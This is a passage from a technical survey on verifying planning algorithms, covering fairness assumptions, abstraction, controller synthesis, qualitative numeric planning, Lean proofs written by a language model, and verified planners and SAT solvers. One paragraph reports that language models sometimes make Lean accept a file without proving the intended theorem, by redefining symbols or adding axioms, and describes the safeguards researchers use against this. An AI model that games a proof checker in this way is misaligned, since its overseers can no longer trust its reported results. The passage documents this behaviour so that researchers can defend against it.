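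| Door may stay shut, round 2 | Depot, Corridor, Office | Office, Corridor, Depot |
| Door may also jam, round 1 | Depot, Corridor, Office, Stairwell, Jammed | Office, Corridor, Depot |
| Door may also jam, round 2 | Depot, Corridor, Office | Office |
| Door may also jam, round 3 | Office | Office |

With the original door, the first round eliminates only Stairwell, and the second eliminates nothing more. With the door that may jam, the first round eliminates Jammed too. In the second round, trying the door is no longer acceptable because one of its outcomes lies outside C. This eliminates Corridor, and also Depot, which leads only to Corridor. The robot has no strong cyclic solution and, as before, no strong solution. It still has a weak solution, since the door may open at the first try.

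### The assumption behind "keep trying"

A strong cyclic solution does not by itself guarantee that the robot arrives. According to Cimatti and colleagues, its runs always have a possibility of terminating, and they achieve the goal if they do. In the terms used for total correctness, the policy satisfies G(stopped → goal) but not F stopped, because the door may stay shut forever.

A fairness assumption supplies the missing part. Cimatti, Roveri and Traverso (1998), in *Automatic OBDD-based Generation of Universal Plans in Non-Deterministic Domains*, state it informally as the assumption that a loop that can end will eventually end. Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues (2021) make it precise in *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions*. A run is fair if, whenever it visits a state infinitely often, each possible successor of that state under the policy follows it infinitely often.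 They prove that a policy is a strong cyclic solution exactly when all its fair runs reach the goal. The argument for the direction that matters for the robot is as follows.

1. Take a strong cyclic solution and suppose that some fair run never reaches the goal. The run cannot get stuck, since the goal can be reached from every state it visits, so it is infinite.
2. There are finitely many states, so the run visits some state s infinitely often.
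3. The policy has a path from s to the goal. By fairness, the next state on that path follows s infinitely often, so the run visits it infinitely often too.
4. The same argument applies to each later state on the path, so the run reaches the goal, which contradicts the supposition.

Only steps 3 and 4 use fairness, and they fail without it. The run that stays in Corridor forever visits Corridor infinitely often but never goes on to Office.

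The definition of fairness has to refer to each state separately. Suppose it required only that an action performed infinitely often produce each of its outcomes infinitely often. Consider a robot building a two-storey house of cards, where adding a storey either succeeds or brings everything down. If the ground storey succeeded every time and the upper storey collapsed every time, the action "add a storey" would both succeed and fail infinitely often, yet the robot would never finish the house. Fairness at each state rules out this run because adding the upper storey must eventually succeed.

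Assuming fairness doesn't limit how many steps a policy may take to reach its goal, because a door that eventually opens may first stay shut for any number of tries. Runs of a strong solution never visit a state twice, so the number of states limits their length.

Fairness is also a liveness property, so an engineer cannot refute it with any finite log and has to justify assuming it from knowledge of the door and the people who use it. One common justification is that the outcomes occur by chance. *Principles of AI Planning* requires every outcome to have a probability above zero. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) calls this kind of assumption stochastic fairness, because it supposes that the outcomes follow some unknown probability distribution.

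### Stating which actions are fair

Strong planners treat every uncertain action as adversarial, as if an opponent might choose its outcome, while strong cyclic planners treat every one as fair. A robot in a real building may face both kinds of uncertainty, such as a door that sometimes sticks and a colleague who tries to keep it out of a room. Rodriguez and colleagues introduced FOND+ planning to let a modeller specify which actions are fair and under what conditions. The modeller writes assumptions of the form A/B, where A and B are sets of actions, to state that the actions in A are fair on any run that performs the actions in B only finitely often. If B is empty, the actions in A are always fair. An action that appears in no A is adversarial.

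The condition B is useful for counters. Suppose a robot is emptying a trolley and the model records only whether any crates remain. Unloading a crate then has two possible outcomes, "some left" and "none left". The robot will eventually empty the trolley if people stop loading it, but not if somebody adds a crate each time the robot removes one. The assumption unload/load expresses this dependence on loading.

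Rodriguez and colleagues illustrate the effect with a four-state model, which we can picture as places in a building. From the lobby, the robot takes a lift that lets it out on either of two landings. On each landing it pushes a door, which leads either to the goal or back to the lobby. Only one policy is possible, and whether it is a solution depends on the assumptions.

| Stated assumptions | Does the policy solve the problem? | Reason |
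|---|---|---|
| None | No | The push may lead back to the lobby every time |
| Rides are fair | No | The robot sees both landings, but every push may still fail |
| Pushes are fair | Yes | A push that can reach the goal will not fail forever |
| Rides are fair; pushes are fair if rides stop | No | Every round includes a ride, so pushes need not be fair |
| Pushes are fair; rides are fair if pushes stop | Yes | The fairness of pushes is enough |
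| Each is fair if the other stops | No | Neither stops, so neither has to be fair |

To check a policy, the planner labels states backwards from the goal. It labels a fair state once at least one successor has a label, and an adversarial state once all its successors have labels. A state with a conditionally fair action counts as fair if every cycle that leads back to it through an action in B also passes through a labelled state. The policy is a solution if every state it can reach gets a label. This procedure checks for a strong solution if no actions are fair, and for a strong cyclic solution if all actions are fair.

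### Faults that only look fair

The planner takes these assumptions as given, so if one is wrong, the proof is valid for the model but may not hold for the real door. Suppose a modeller leaves out Jammed and records every failed push as a return to Corridor. The planner finds a strong cyclic solution, which is to keep pushing. If the lock then breaks, the real robot pushes until its battery runs out. The proof relies on the assumption that a door that failed to open this time may open next time, which is true of a door that people open and close but not of one with a broken lock.

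An adversary causes the same failure. If somebody holds the door shut whenever the robot approaches, the door can open at other times, but never when the robot needs it to. Nebel and Mattmüller note that fairness is incompatible with treating the uncertainty as an opponent, who might prevent some outcomes. If the modeller leaves the push out of the fairness assumptions, the planner reports that no solution exists, so the modeller at least gets a warning.

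A better model gives the robot another action: calling a porter, who can open any door, jammed or not. If the robot can recognise a jam, the policy "call the porter in Jammed, otherwise try the door" is a strong cyclic solution. If a jammed door looks just like a shut one, the robot cannot base its action on the difference, but it can count its tries and call the porter after five failures. That policy is a strong solution that takes at most seven steps: one to drive out, five tries and the call. It needs no fairness assumption about the door, but its proof assumes that the porter always comes.

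### Too many states

These algorithms take modest time relative to the number of states. The strong cyclic procedure needs at most about n² rounds for n states. But n doubles with every true-or-false fact added to the model, and the robot's model tracks 300 of them. Nebel and Mattmüller report that finding strong cyclic plans from a compact description is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

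Experiments by Rodriguez and colleagues show this growth on a small scale. They compared their planner, FOND-ASP, which lists every reachable state, with PRP, an older planner that can compute compact policies without doing so. In one family of problems, each additional counter doubles the number of states. They ran PRP on a translated version of each problem.

| Counters | Reachable states | FOND-ASP | PRP |
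|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.04 s | 0.58 s |
| 6 | 128 | 1.26 s | 2.53 s |
| 8 | 512 | 54.37 s | 6.96 s |
| 10 | 2,048 | out of memory | 21.94 s |

FOND-ASP ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory on a problem with about two thousand states, because the logic program it builds grows with the square of the number of states. It can express combinations of assumptions that PRP cannot, so a modeller who needs them may have to accept a smaller model. The alternative for such combinations is a general temporal logic tool, but STRIX, the one in the comparison, did worse. In this family of problems, it solved one with 64 states in about 15 minutes and ran out of time at 128.

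Symbolic model checking, the technique in MBP, describes sets of states with formulas instead of listing the states. In a model with 300 true-or-false facts, the formula "door 7 is open" describes 2²⁹⁹ states, and the planner can compute the predecessors of the whole set in one operation. This works well as long as the formulas stay short, but some sets have no short formula.

Another approach explores only the states that a promising policy can reach. As Nebel and Mattmüller explain, the planner calls an ordinary classical planner as if it could choose the outcome of each action. For the delivery robot, that gives "drive out, try the door, and it opens". The planner then plans for the outcomes it ignored. If the door stays shut, the robot is in Corridor, for which the policy already has an action, so the planner finishes without exploring Stairwell. With the door that may jam, it finds no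 plan from Jammed, forbids trying the door in Corridor, and backtracks to Depot, where it reports failure.

### What an abstraction preserves

Modellers also reduce the number of states by merging them, which is called abstraction. Under the standard rule, one merged state has a step to another whenever any state inside the first has a step to any state inside the second. Every run of the real system then has a counterpart in the smaller model. If every run of the smaller model reaches the goal, every real run does too, provided that no merged state contains both goal and non-goal states and that a stuck state counts as having a step to itself.

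The reverse does not hold, because merging states can add loops. If the corridor is 50 metres long and the model has one state per metre, a model checker can prove that the robot reaches the door in 50 one-metre steps. If we merge these states into a single Corridor, every step but the last goes from Corridor to Corridor. The checker now reports a run in which the robot drives along the corridor forever, which the real robot cannot do. The trolley model has the same fault, since it allows the robot to unload crates forever without emptying the trolley. The assumption unload/load excludes that run. Such a false alarm takes up the engineer's time but does not lead to a false proof.

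Informal simplification can be worse, because it can remove loops. Suppose the real robot returns to the depot to recharge whenever its battery is low, and an old battery no longer lasts as far as the office. The robot then shuttles between depot and corridor forever. A modeller who considers the battery an unnecessary detail may delete it and the return trip. In the resulting model, the robot always continues to the door, so the checker proves that the robot reaches the door. The merging rule would have kept the step from Corridor to Depot after the battery level was deleted, because some low-battery states have that step, and the checker would have found the loop.

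Even a correct abstraction preserves only claims about every run. A claim that some run reaches the goal can be true of the merged model and false of the real one, and both weak and strong cyclic solutions depend on such claims. For example, the rule permits merging Jammed with Corridor, and "keep trying" is a strong cyclic solution in the merged model, but in the real system a robot at a jammed door has no path to the office. A strong solution in the merged model also holds in the real system, but an engineer who relies on a strong cyclic one has to check that whenever a merged state can reach the goal, every real state in it can too.

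### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

Engineers can also use synthesis, in which a tool constructs a controller directly from a temporal logic specification instead of checking an existing policy. The specification usually has the form A → G, where A states assumptions about the environment and G states what the controller guarantees (G is not the temporal operator here). Because an implication is true whenever its first part is false, a controller can satisfy the specification by preventing the environment from meeting the assumptions.

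*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) demonstrates this with a small maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the outer columns, so the middle column is the only way between the rows. A robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever, while a second robot acts as a moving obstacle. The task would be impossible if the obstacle could stay in the middle column, so the specification assumes that it keeps visiting the other two corners, which forces it to clear the passage repeatedly.

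The sensible strategy is to wait until the obstacle has passed and then cross, but slugs, a standard synthesis tool, produced a different one. Once the obstacle has moved to the upper row, the robot drives into the lower left corner, one of the two that the obstacle has to visit, and stays there forever. If the obstacle does not move at the start, the robot parks in the middle passage. In both cases the obstacle can no longer visit both corners, as the specification assumes it will, so the specification is satisfied even though the robot never reaches the upper left corner.

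Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement they call non-conflictingness. At every point of every run the controller allows, the environment must still be able to fulfil its assumptions. Parking in the obstacle's corner violates this. The requirement resembles the definition of a strong cyclic solution, except that the environment's goals must stay reachable instead of the robot's.

An engineer cannot add the requirement to the specification as another temporal formula of the kind used so far, because such a formula applies to each run separately, whereas non-conflictingness depends on which other runs are possible. Similarly, a run in which the retrying robot's door stays shut forever is harmless to a strong cyclic solution as long as the door could have opened at each try, but the solution would fail if that same run were the only possible one. The requirement therefore needed a new algorithm,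 which nests four fixpoints where the usual one nests three. Its worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states.

In practice, the new non-conflicting controllers are larger and take longer to compute. On every maze of the original kind that Majumdar and colleagues tried, the standard algorithm returned a controller that blocks the obstacle. For a maze with 20 rows, that controller had 64 states and took 21 seconds to compute, while the non-conflicting controller had 5,799 states and took 201 seconds. Much of the difference in size arises because blocking is a simple strategy. When the researchers let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so that the robot could not block it, the standard controller for the same maze grew to 3,926 states and the non-conflicting one had 6,000.

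Non-conflictingness requires only that the environment has some way to satisfy the assumptions made about it, but a real environment may be unable to act in that way. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right. Their robot waits in the passage for the obstacle to reach the upper right, where it would block the obstacle's path.

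## Plans with loops: proofs that hold for problems of any size

Generalised planning is the search for one policy or program, usually with loops, that solves every instance of a problem. For example, a policy for uncovering the bottom block of a tower is to keep moving the top block to the table until the bottom one is clear. A model checker needs a finite model, so it can prove that this policy works for a tower of five blocks, and then for a tower of six, but no finite number of these checks covers every height, which requires a single proof about infinitely many towers.

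### Counters that are only zero or positive

*Qualitative Numeric Planning* (Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2011) introduced a model that makes such proofs possible by discarding most information about quantities. In a qualitative numeric problem, or QNP, some variables hold non-negative numbers. For these variables, conditions and goals can specify only whether the value is zero or positive. An action can raise or lower such a variable by an unknown amount, which may differ each time, but can lower it only if it is positive.

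Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Qualitative Numerical Planning*, also allow true-or-false facts. They model the tower with one variable, n, for the number of blocks above the one we want, and one fact, whether the gripper is holding a block. The goal is n = 0, and there are two actions:

- Pick up: if the gripper is empty and n is positive, the gripper takes a block and n falls.
- Put aside: if the gripper is full, it lets go of the block and n stays the same.

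The policy picks up a block when the gripper is empty and puts it aside when the gripper is full. In the model, the gripper is either full or empty and the block count is either zero or positive, so there are only four combinations, which cover every tower.

QNPs assume that every decrease either lowers a variable by at least some minimum ε > 0 or brings it to zero, which rules out a variable that keeps halving and never reaches zero. For a count of blocks, ε is 1. A policy solves the QNP if, for every ε, all its runs reach the goal. The policy may depend only on which variables are zero. Srivastava and colleagues proved that whenever a policy that uses the exact values solves the problem, some policy that ignores them does too.

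### Why a strong cyclic solution is not enough

A planner can replace each variable with the fact "this variable is zero". Lowering the variable then has two possible outcomes: it stays positive or becomes zero. This turns the QNP into a FOND problem, the kind that strong cyclic planners solve.

The two problems differ in what they assume about endless runs. Under the fairness assumption of strong cyclic planning, repeatedly lowering a variable eventually brings it to zero, even if another action keeps raising it. In a QNP, repeated lowering is guaranteed to bring the variable to zero only if the raising stops. The trolley-emptying example needed the same assumption, written unload/load. Rodriguez and colleagues show that QNP planning is a special case of their FOND+ planning.

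A policy therefore solves a QNP exactly when it is a strong cyclic solution of the FOND problem and also terminates. Together the two conditions give total correctness.

### The Sieve test

Srivastava and colleagues use an algorithm called Sieve to test whether a policy terminates. Sieve works on the policy graph. Each node in the graph is a state the policy can reach, described by which facts hold and whether each numeric variable is zero or positive, and each edge is a possible step.

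1. Divide the graph into strongly connected components. Within a component, every state can be reached from every other.
2. Find a component and a variable such that some action in the component lowers the variable and none raises it.
3. Delete the edges inside the component that lower this variable.
4. Repeat from step 1. If no cycle remains, the policy terminates. If a cycle remains and there is nothing left to delete, it doesn't.

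Suppose the delivery robot has x parcels on board and is y metres from the next office. Driving lowers y. Once y is zero, the robot delivers a parcel, which lowers x and raises y to the distance to the following office. The goal is x = 0.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| x > 0, y > 0 | Drive | the same state; or x > 0, y = 0 |
| x > 0, y = 0 | Deliver | x > 0, y > 0; or x = 0 (goal) |

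The two states in the left-hand column form a component, since the robot can get from either to the other. Delivering lowers x and nothing raises it, so Sieve deletes the edge from "deliver" back to "drive". In the only cycle left, the robot drives and is still short of the office. Delivering was the only action that raised y, and it is no longer part of a cycle, so Sieve deletes the edge for driving as well. No cycle remains, so the policy terminates for any number of parcels and any distances. As in the loop with customer-set allowances, the starting values don't limit the number of steps.

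Suppose the robot has to empty room A, which holds x crates, while room B holds y. It carries some crates from A to B, which lowers x and raises y. If A is still not empty, it carries some crates from B back to A, which lowers y and raises x, and then starts again. The whole loop is one component, and both variables rise and fall within it, so Sieve can delete nothing and reports that the policy does not terminate. With five crates in each room and one crate per trip, the robot moves the same crate back and forth forever. Yet the policy is a strong cyclic solution, because in the FOND problem any trip out of A might take the last crate.

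Sieve is right when it reports termination, for the following reason.

1. Suppose a run never ends. The graph is finite, so from some point on the run stays inside one component.
2. Let v be a variable that this component lowers and never raises. Each decrease takes off at least ε, so after finitely many decreases v is zero and no action can lower it again.
3. The run therefore eventually stops using the edges that lower v, and they can be deleted without losing any endless run. The same argument applies to the smaller graph.
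4. When no cycle is left, there is no endless run either.

To justify a report of non-termination, Srivastava and colleagues construct an endless run. They choose large starting values and, on each pass through the loop, raise each variable by more than the loop subtracts from it. This shows that the QNP allows an endless run, although the real system may not. For example, a robot that always takes two crates out of room A when it can and brings one back will empty the room, but Sieve still reports non-termination because the model doesn't record how many crates the robot moves.

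Sieve also distinguishes between policies that a strong cyclic planner treats as equally good. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, a robot can dismantle a tower by tapping it, which may topple it, or by removing the top block. Tapping until the tower falls is a strong cyclic solution, but only removing blocks is certain to finish.

### The cost of finding a policy

Sieve takes polynomial time in the number of states that the policy reaches, but a planner still has to find a policy to test. Srivastava and colleagues' planner generated candidates one by one. It took 0.02 seconds on a problem in which a snow-blower clears a driveway but throws snow onto the walkway, which then has to be shovelled, and 30 seconds on one in which a robot collects rubbish and empties its container. Larger problems can quickly become intractable because the number of policies is doubly exponential in the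 number of variables.

Bonet and Geffner translate a QNP into a FOND problem whose strong cyclic solutions all terminate, which avoids generating and testing policies. The translation adds a stack that lists, in order, the variables the policy is currently decreasing. No action may increase a variable while it is on the stack. Variables go onto the stack in the order Sieve would remove them, so the parcel count goes on before the distance. Counters limit how many loops the policy can start at each level of the stack.

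An earlier translation, sketched in 2017, used only a flag for each variable. While the flag was set, no action could raise the variable, and the policy could clear the flag once the variable reached zero. Bonet and Geffner's counterexample is a policy that sets the flag, lowers the variable to zero, clears the flag, raises the variable and starts again. This policy never terminates, but the translation accepted it.

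They also translate FOND problems into QNPs. To simulate an uncertain action, the QNP raises a variable by an unknown amount, then lowers it while cycling through the action's possible outcomes. The outcome that is current when the variable reaches zero takes effect.

Both translations take polynomial time, so deciding whether a QNP has a solution is EXPTIME-complete, as it is for FOND problems. This complexity is measured in the size of the QNP, which may be far smaller than the instances it covers. For example, the block-clearing model has one fact and one variable however tall the tower is.

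### Exact numbers and task hierarchies

If every action changed a variable by exactly 1, no algorithm could decide for every policy whether it terminates. Srivastava and colleagues note that such policies could represent any abacus program. These programs can only add 1 to a register, subtract 1 and test for zero, but they can compute anything a computer can. Policies cannot represent them when the amounts are unknown, because a program cannot store a number in a register without controlling how much it adds.

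In 2002, Malte Helmert used abacus programs to prove that numeric planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell, for every problem with exact numbers, whether a plan exists. A planner that tries all plans in order of length will find one that works if there is one, but may search forever if there isn't. Helal and Lakemeyer (2025), in *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, examine how small a change can make a decidable class of problems undecidable. They consider problems whose actions add constants to the variables and whose conditions are linear inequalities.

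| Numeric variables | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| One | Decidable |
| Two, with no true-or-false facts | Decidable |
| Two, with one true-or-false fact | Undecidable |
| Three | Undecidable |

For two variables, Helal and Lakemeyer treat each state as a point on a grid. The conditions divide the grid into finitely many regions, and the same actions are available throughout each region. Their algorithm searches through arithmetic progressions of points instead of single states, so it can cover infinitely many states and still stop.

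Giving every number a fixed maximum also helps, because it leaves only finitely many states. *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* finds decidable cases by limiting how the variables depend on one another. Allowing only one variable in each condition is not enough by itself to guarantee decidability.

Hierarchical task networks, or HTNs, raise the same difficulty even without numbers. An HTN planner starts with a task, such as "deliver all parcels", and uses methods to break it down until only executable actions remain. A method may break "deliver all parcels" into "deliver one parcel" and "deliver all parcels" again, so the process may never end. Erol, Hendler and Nau proved that plan existence is undecidable for unrestricted HTNs. It becomes decidable if no task can reappear in its own breakdown, because there are then only finitely many breakdowns to check. *On the Decidability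 of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* shows that it also becomes decidable if the planner can insert tasks that no method calls for. If a plan exists, the shortest one then has a bounded length, so a planner that has tried everything up to the bound can correctly report that there is no plan.

### When the counters misdescribe the domain

A proof about a QNP applies to real towers only if the counters change as they do in the model. Picking up a block must always lower n. If the gripper can slip, an attempt may leave n unchanged, and the robot may try forever. Putting a block aside must never raise n, so the proof fails for a robot that puts blocks back on the same tower. The table also needs room for every block, or the robot may get stuck halfway through.

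An abstraction is sound if a policy that reaches the goal in the abstract model also solves every concrete instance the model is meant to cover. Cui, Kuang and Liu automated proofs of soundness in 2023. According to *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026), Cui, Kuang and Liu's method has succeeded only on simple cases, such as clearing a single block or delivering packages with a single vehicle.

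### Programs written and proved by a language model

A language model can also write a generalised plan as an ordinary program, without any counters. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) had models write Python programs for 17 standard planning domains and tested the programs on sample tasks. The best configuration solved 82% of the tasks on average. In 14 domains, at least one program solved all the sample tasks. The researchers read these programs and argued by hand, without machine checking, that they solve every task the domain's problem generator can produce.

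The September 2026 paper replaces the hand analysis with proofs in Lean, a programming language that is also a theorem prover. Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks every proof.

1. A converter translates the domain from PDDL, the standard planning language, into Lean.
2. GPT-5.6-Sol writes a Lean program, solve, that takes a starting state s and a goal g and returns a plan. The program has to pass six small test tasks.
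3. The model writes a proof of a fixed theorem: for every valid s and g, each action in solve(s, g) is possible when its turn comes, and the last one leaves the world in a state that satisfies g.
4. If the kernel rejects the proof, the model gets the error message and tries again.

The theorem proves that the plan succeeds on infinitely many instances. It also guarantees that the plan stops, because a Lean list is finite and Lean requires a termination proof for any recursive function whose behaviour is used in a proof.

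People still have to define which tasks count as valid. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks a one-way path to a gate, collecting spanners that can each tighten only one nut. The researchers specified, among other things, that the path has no cycles and that there are at least as many spanners as nuts. Without the second condition, the theorem would be false. They also supplied invariants, such as "every nut is either tight or loose", and the model had to prove that each action preserves them. The proof gives no guarantee for a task that breaks these conditions. A user also has to trust the converter, for which the researchers give a pen-and-paper argument of correctness.

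Language models sometimes get Lean to accept a file without proving the intended result, for example by redefining a symbol in the theorem or adding an axiom. Stein and colleagues therefore reject custom notation, require the file to state the theorem word for word, allow only Lean's standard axioms, and recheck the finished file from scratch with a separate checker.

The researchers obtained programs with accepted proofs for 12 of 13 domains, in 9 to 54 minutes each. For seven domains, the model wrote the whole proof at once and repaired it in a few rounds. For the other five, it first sketched the proof as a series of lemmas and then proved them one at a time. The researchers gave the model pseudocode from the earlier work, which they had checked and corrected where necessary, so it did not have to discover the strategies itself. One of the 12 domains was Rovers, for which the earlier work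 had no hand proof.

The exception was Transport. Its program solved every easy and medium task from the 2023 planning competition, but the model never completed a proof, so there is still no machine proof that the program solves every valid Transport task.

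## The search itself: verified planners, reasoners and checkable answers

The programs that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote compute a plan directly from the task. Most planners must search for one instead. A proof that a plan works does not show that the planner will find it, or that the search will stop if no plan exists.

### How long a shortest plan can be

A search through a finite classical planning problem can always be made to stop. If n true-or-false facts describe the world, there are at most 2ⁿ states. If a plan visits the same state twice, removing the steps between the two visits leaves a plan that still reaches the goal, because the outcome of each later action depends only on the current state. A shortest plan therefore never repeats a state, so it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20. A planner that has tried every plan up to this length without reaching the goal can stop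 and report that no plan exists.

Some problems need a plan of the full length. Suppose the facts are the digits of a binary counter that starts at all 0s and has to reach all 1s. Each digit has one action, which adds 1 to the counter by changing that digit from 0 to 1 and every digit to its right from 1 to 0. With 20 digits there are only 20 actions, but the shortest plan takes about 12 days at one action per second.

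Most problems have far shorter plans, and for them the bound is too high to be useful. A robot whose model tracks 300 facts may need ten steps to deliver a parcel, while the bound is 2³⁰⁰ − 1. Abdulaziz and Berger (2020), in *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths*, discuss two tighter bounds:

- The diameter is the greatest distance between any two states, measured along the shortest path from one to the other.
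- The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest path that visits no state twice.

In one example with two facts, a single action leads from any state to any other. The diameter is 1, but the recurrence diameter is 3, which is no better than 2² − 1. The diameter never exceeds the recurrence diameter and can be exponentially smaller. However, all known methods for computing either one exactly may have to build the whole state space, which planners are designed to avoid. Practical methods split the problem into small parts, compute a bound for each part and combine the results. Abdulaziz and Berger compute the recurrence diameters of the parts because these yield a bound for the whole problem, while the diameters do not. Their bounds were often orders of magnitude smaller than earlier ones and helped an existing planner solve more problems.

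A bound on plan length that is high enough to find some plan may be too low to find the cheapest. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) gives an example with diameter 1 in which a plan of two steps costs less than any shorter one.

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a classical problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. A planner can therefore avoid storing all 2ⁿ states of a problem with n facts. To check whether a plan of at most 2ᵏ steps leads from state s to state t, it can try every state in turn as the halfway point and run the same check on each half, with a limit of 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. It stores only one halfway point per level of recursion. For 300 facts, that takes a few tens of kilobytes, but the first level alone may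 have 2³⁰⁰ halfway points to try.

"Complete" means that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into planning. A planner that was fast on every input could therefore solve all of those problems quickly, which most researchers believe is impossible.

### Planners that never answer "no"

Many planners look for a plan of length 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. In SAT-based planning, which Kautz and Selman introduced in 1992, the planner writes a logical formula for each length h and passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true and false that satisfy the formula. The variables stand for statements such as "the robot is in Corridor at time 1" and "the robot drives out at time 0". The formula requires the following:

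- The initial facts hold at time 0 and the goal holds at time h.
- If an action takes place at time t, its preconditions hold at t and its effects at t + 1.
- A fact changes between t and t + 1 only if an action that changes it takes place at t.

Without the third requirement, the solver could move the robot from Depot to Office without any action.

If the delivery robot starts in Stairwell, all of these formulas are unsatisfiable. Each call to the solver stops, but without a bound on plan length, the planner keeps trying longer plans and never finishes. The robot has four possible positions, so a shortest plan has at most three steps, and the planner can report after h = 3 that no plan exists. For a model with 300 facts, the same argument gives a bound of 2³⁰⁰ − 1 steps. A formula covering that many steps would not fit into any computer, so a SAT-based planner can prove unsolvability only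 if it has a much tighter bound.

### Solvers that always stop and provers that may not

A SAT solver can always stop because n variables have only 2ⁿ combinations of values. A basic solver gives values to the variables one at a time. When it meets a contradiction, it undoes its latest choice and tries the opposite value. To prove that it stops, we can use a lexicographic ranking function, the pair (combinations not yet ruled out, variables without a value). Choosing a value lowers the second number without raising the first. A contradiction rules out at least one combination, which lowers the first number, so it doesn't matter that undoing choices raises the second.

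Modern solvers learn new clauses from contradictions, discard some to save memory, and restart from time to time. A solver that discards what it has learned may have to rule out the same combinations again, so the number left to rule out can rise. If it always restarts too soon, it may repeat the same work forever. One remedy is to make the intervals between restarts grow.

First-order logic adds "for every" and "there exists", and can describe infinitely many objects. Suppose a prover is given the fact that parcel 0 is heavy and the rule that if parcel k is heavy, so is parcel k + 1. It can prove that parcel 5 is heavy by applying the rule five times. But if the question is whether parcel 0 is fragile, a prover that simply keeps drawing conclusions will derive that parcel 1 is heavy, then parcel 2, and so on forever. A better prover could stop because no rule mentions fragility, but no prover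 can detect every statement that has no proof, because such a prover could solve the halting problem.

If a proof exists, a well-designed prover will find it. Every proof is finite, so a prover that works through all possible derivations in order of length must eventually reach it. This property is called semi-decidability, which means that the prover always answers when the answer is yes but may never answer otherwise. If a first-order prover has run for an hour without an answer, the proof may be one step away or may not exist. To be sure of finding a proof, the prover must not keep applying one rule forever and neglect the others. This is a fairness condition like the one for the office door, except that the programmer can enforce it with a queue instead of assuming it.

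### Verifying the program

One way to justify trust in an answer is to prove that the program that produced it is correct. Much of this work uses Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover that, like Lean, relies on a small trusted kernel to check every proof. Isabelle/HOL can also turn verified definitions into executable code.

In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) verified a plan validator, a program that steps through a plan and checks that every action is possible and that the last one achieves the goal. They proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid. Their definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code in VAL, the best-known validator, and 163 in INVAL, which its author wrote to follow the definitions closely. Somebody still has to read those 50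 lines and agree that they define "valid" correctly. To lower the risk of a mistake, Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved that their definition has several consequences that any sensible definition should have.

The verified program is fast because Abdulaziz and Lammich replaced the abstract definitions step by step with efficient algorithms, proving each replacement correct. The table gives the longest time each validator took in three domains where all three validators accepted the same number of plans.

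| Domain | Plans | VAL | INVAL | Verified validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 406 | 0.05 s | 0.36 s | 0.02 s |
| Rover | 70 | 0.09 s | 0.86 s | 0.12 s |
| Visitall | 70 | 0.53 s | 50.99 s | 1.30 s |

The comparison exposed faults in both older tools. VAL crashed on 111 problems from planning competitions. It could also accept a wrong plan, because it confused facts that were identical once spaces were removed. For example, an action that required "P OA OB" could go ahead if "P O AOB" was true, since both became POAOB. INVAL ran forever on problems with circular type definitions if its type checker was on. The competition problems had not revealed VAL's wrong verdicts or INVAL's failure to terminate. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, later verified a validator for plans whose actions have durations.

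A validator can confirm a plan but has nothing to check when a planner reports that there is none. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, verified the two translations that a SAT-based planner needs, from planning problem to formula and from the solver's answer back to a plan. They proved that:

- if a plan of length at most h exists, the formula for h is satisfiable;
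- if the second translation returns a plan, that plan is valid.

The first theorem justifies the answer "no plan of this length", provided the solver correctly reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. The theorems do not cover actions whose effects depend on extra conditions.

The executable program has about 1,200 lines and the proof about 17,500. The verified encoder was roughly ten times slower than Madagascar, an established SAT-based planner, and often ran out of memory because it built the whole formula before writing any of it out. In the logistics domain, the solver Kissat found solutions for 986 of Madagascar's formulas and 358 of the verified encoder's. When the verified encoder finished, Kissat usually solved its formulas faster than Madagascar's.

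In at least 24 instances, Madagascar produced an unsatisfiable formula although a plan of the required length existed. This fault makes a planner wrongly report that no such plan exists, and no plan validator can catch the error.

The SAT solver needs a proof as well. *Formalization of Abstract State Transition Systems for SAT* (2011) models solvers as a series of increasingly detailed transition systems, with proofs in Isabelle/HOL. *Verification of a DPLL Transition System in Rocq* (2026) applies the approach to DPLL, a classic SAT algorithm, in the Rocq theorem prover. In 2018, Blanchette, Fleury, Lammich and Weidenbach verified abstract rules for clause learning, forgetting and restarts, and derived an executable solver from them. At that time the solver learned clauses but did not yet forget them or restart. It is proved to stop with the right answer on every formula. Abdulaziz and Kurz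 describe it as slightly slower than Minisat, a widely used unverified solver. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, also lists a verified first-order prover by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, but even a verified prover of this kind cannot be guaranteed to stop on every question.

Abdulaziz and Kurz point out that their translations were the last missing part of a fully verified planner. An existing verified program computes an upper bound on the plan length, their encoder writes the formula for that length, and the verified solver determines whether that formula can be satisfied. In principle, the combination always stops, with either a valid plan or a correct "no plan exists".

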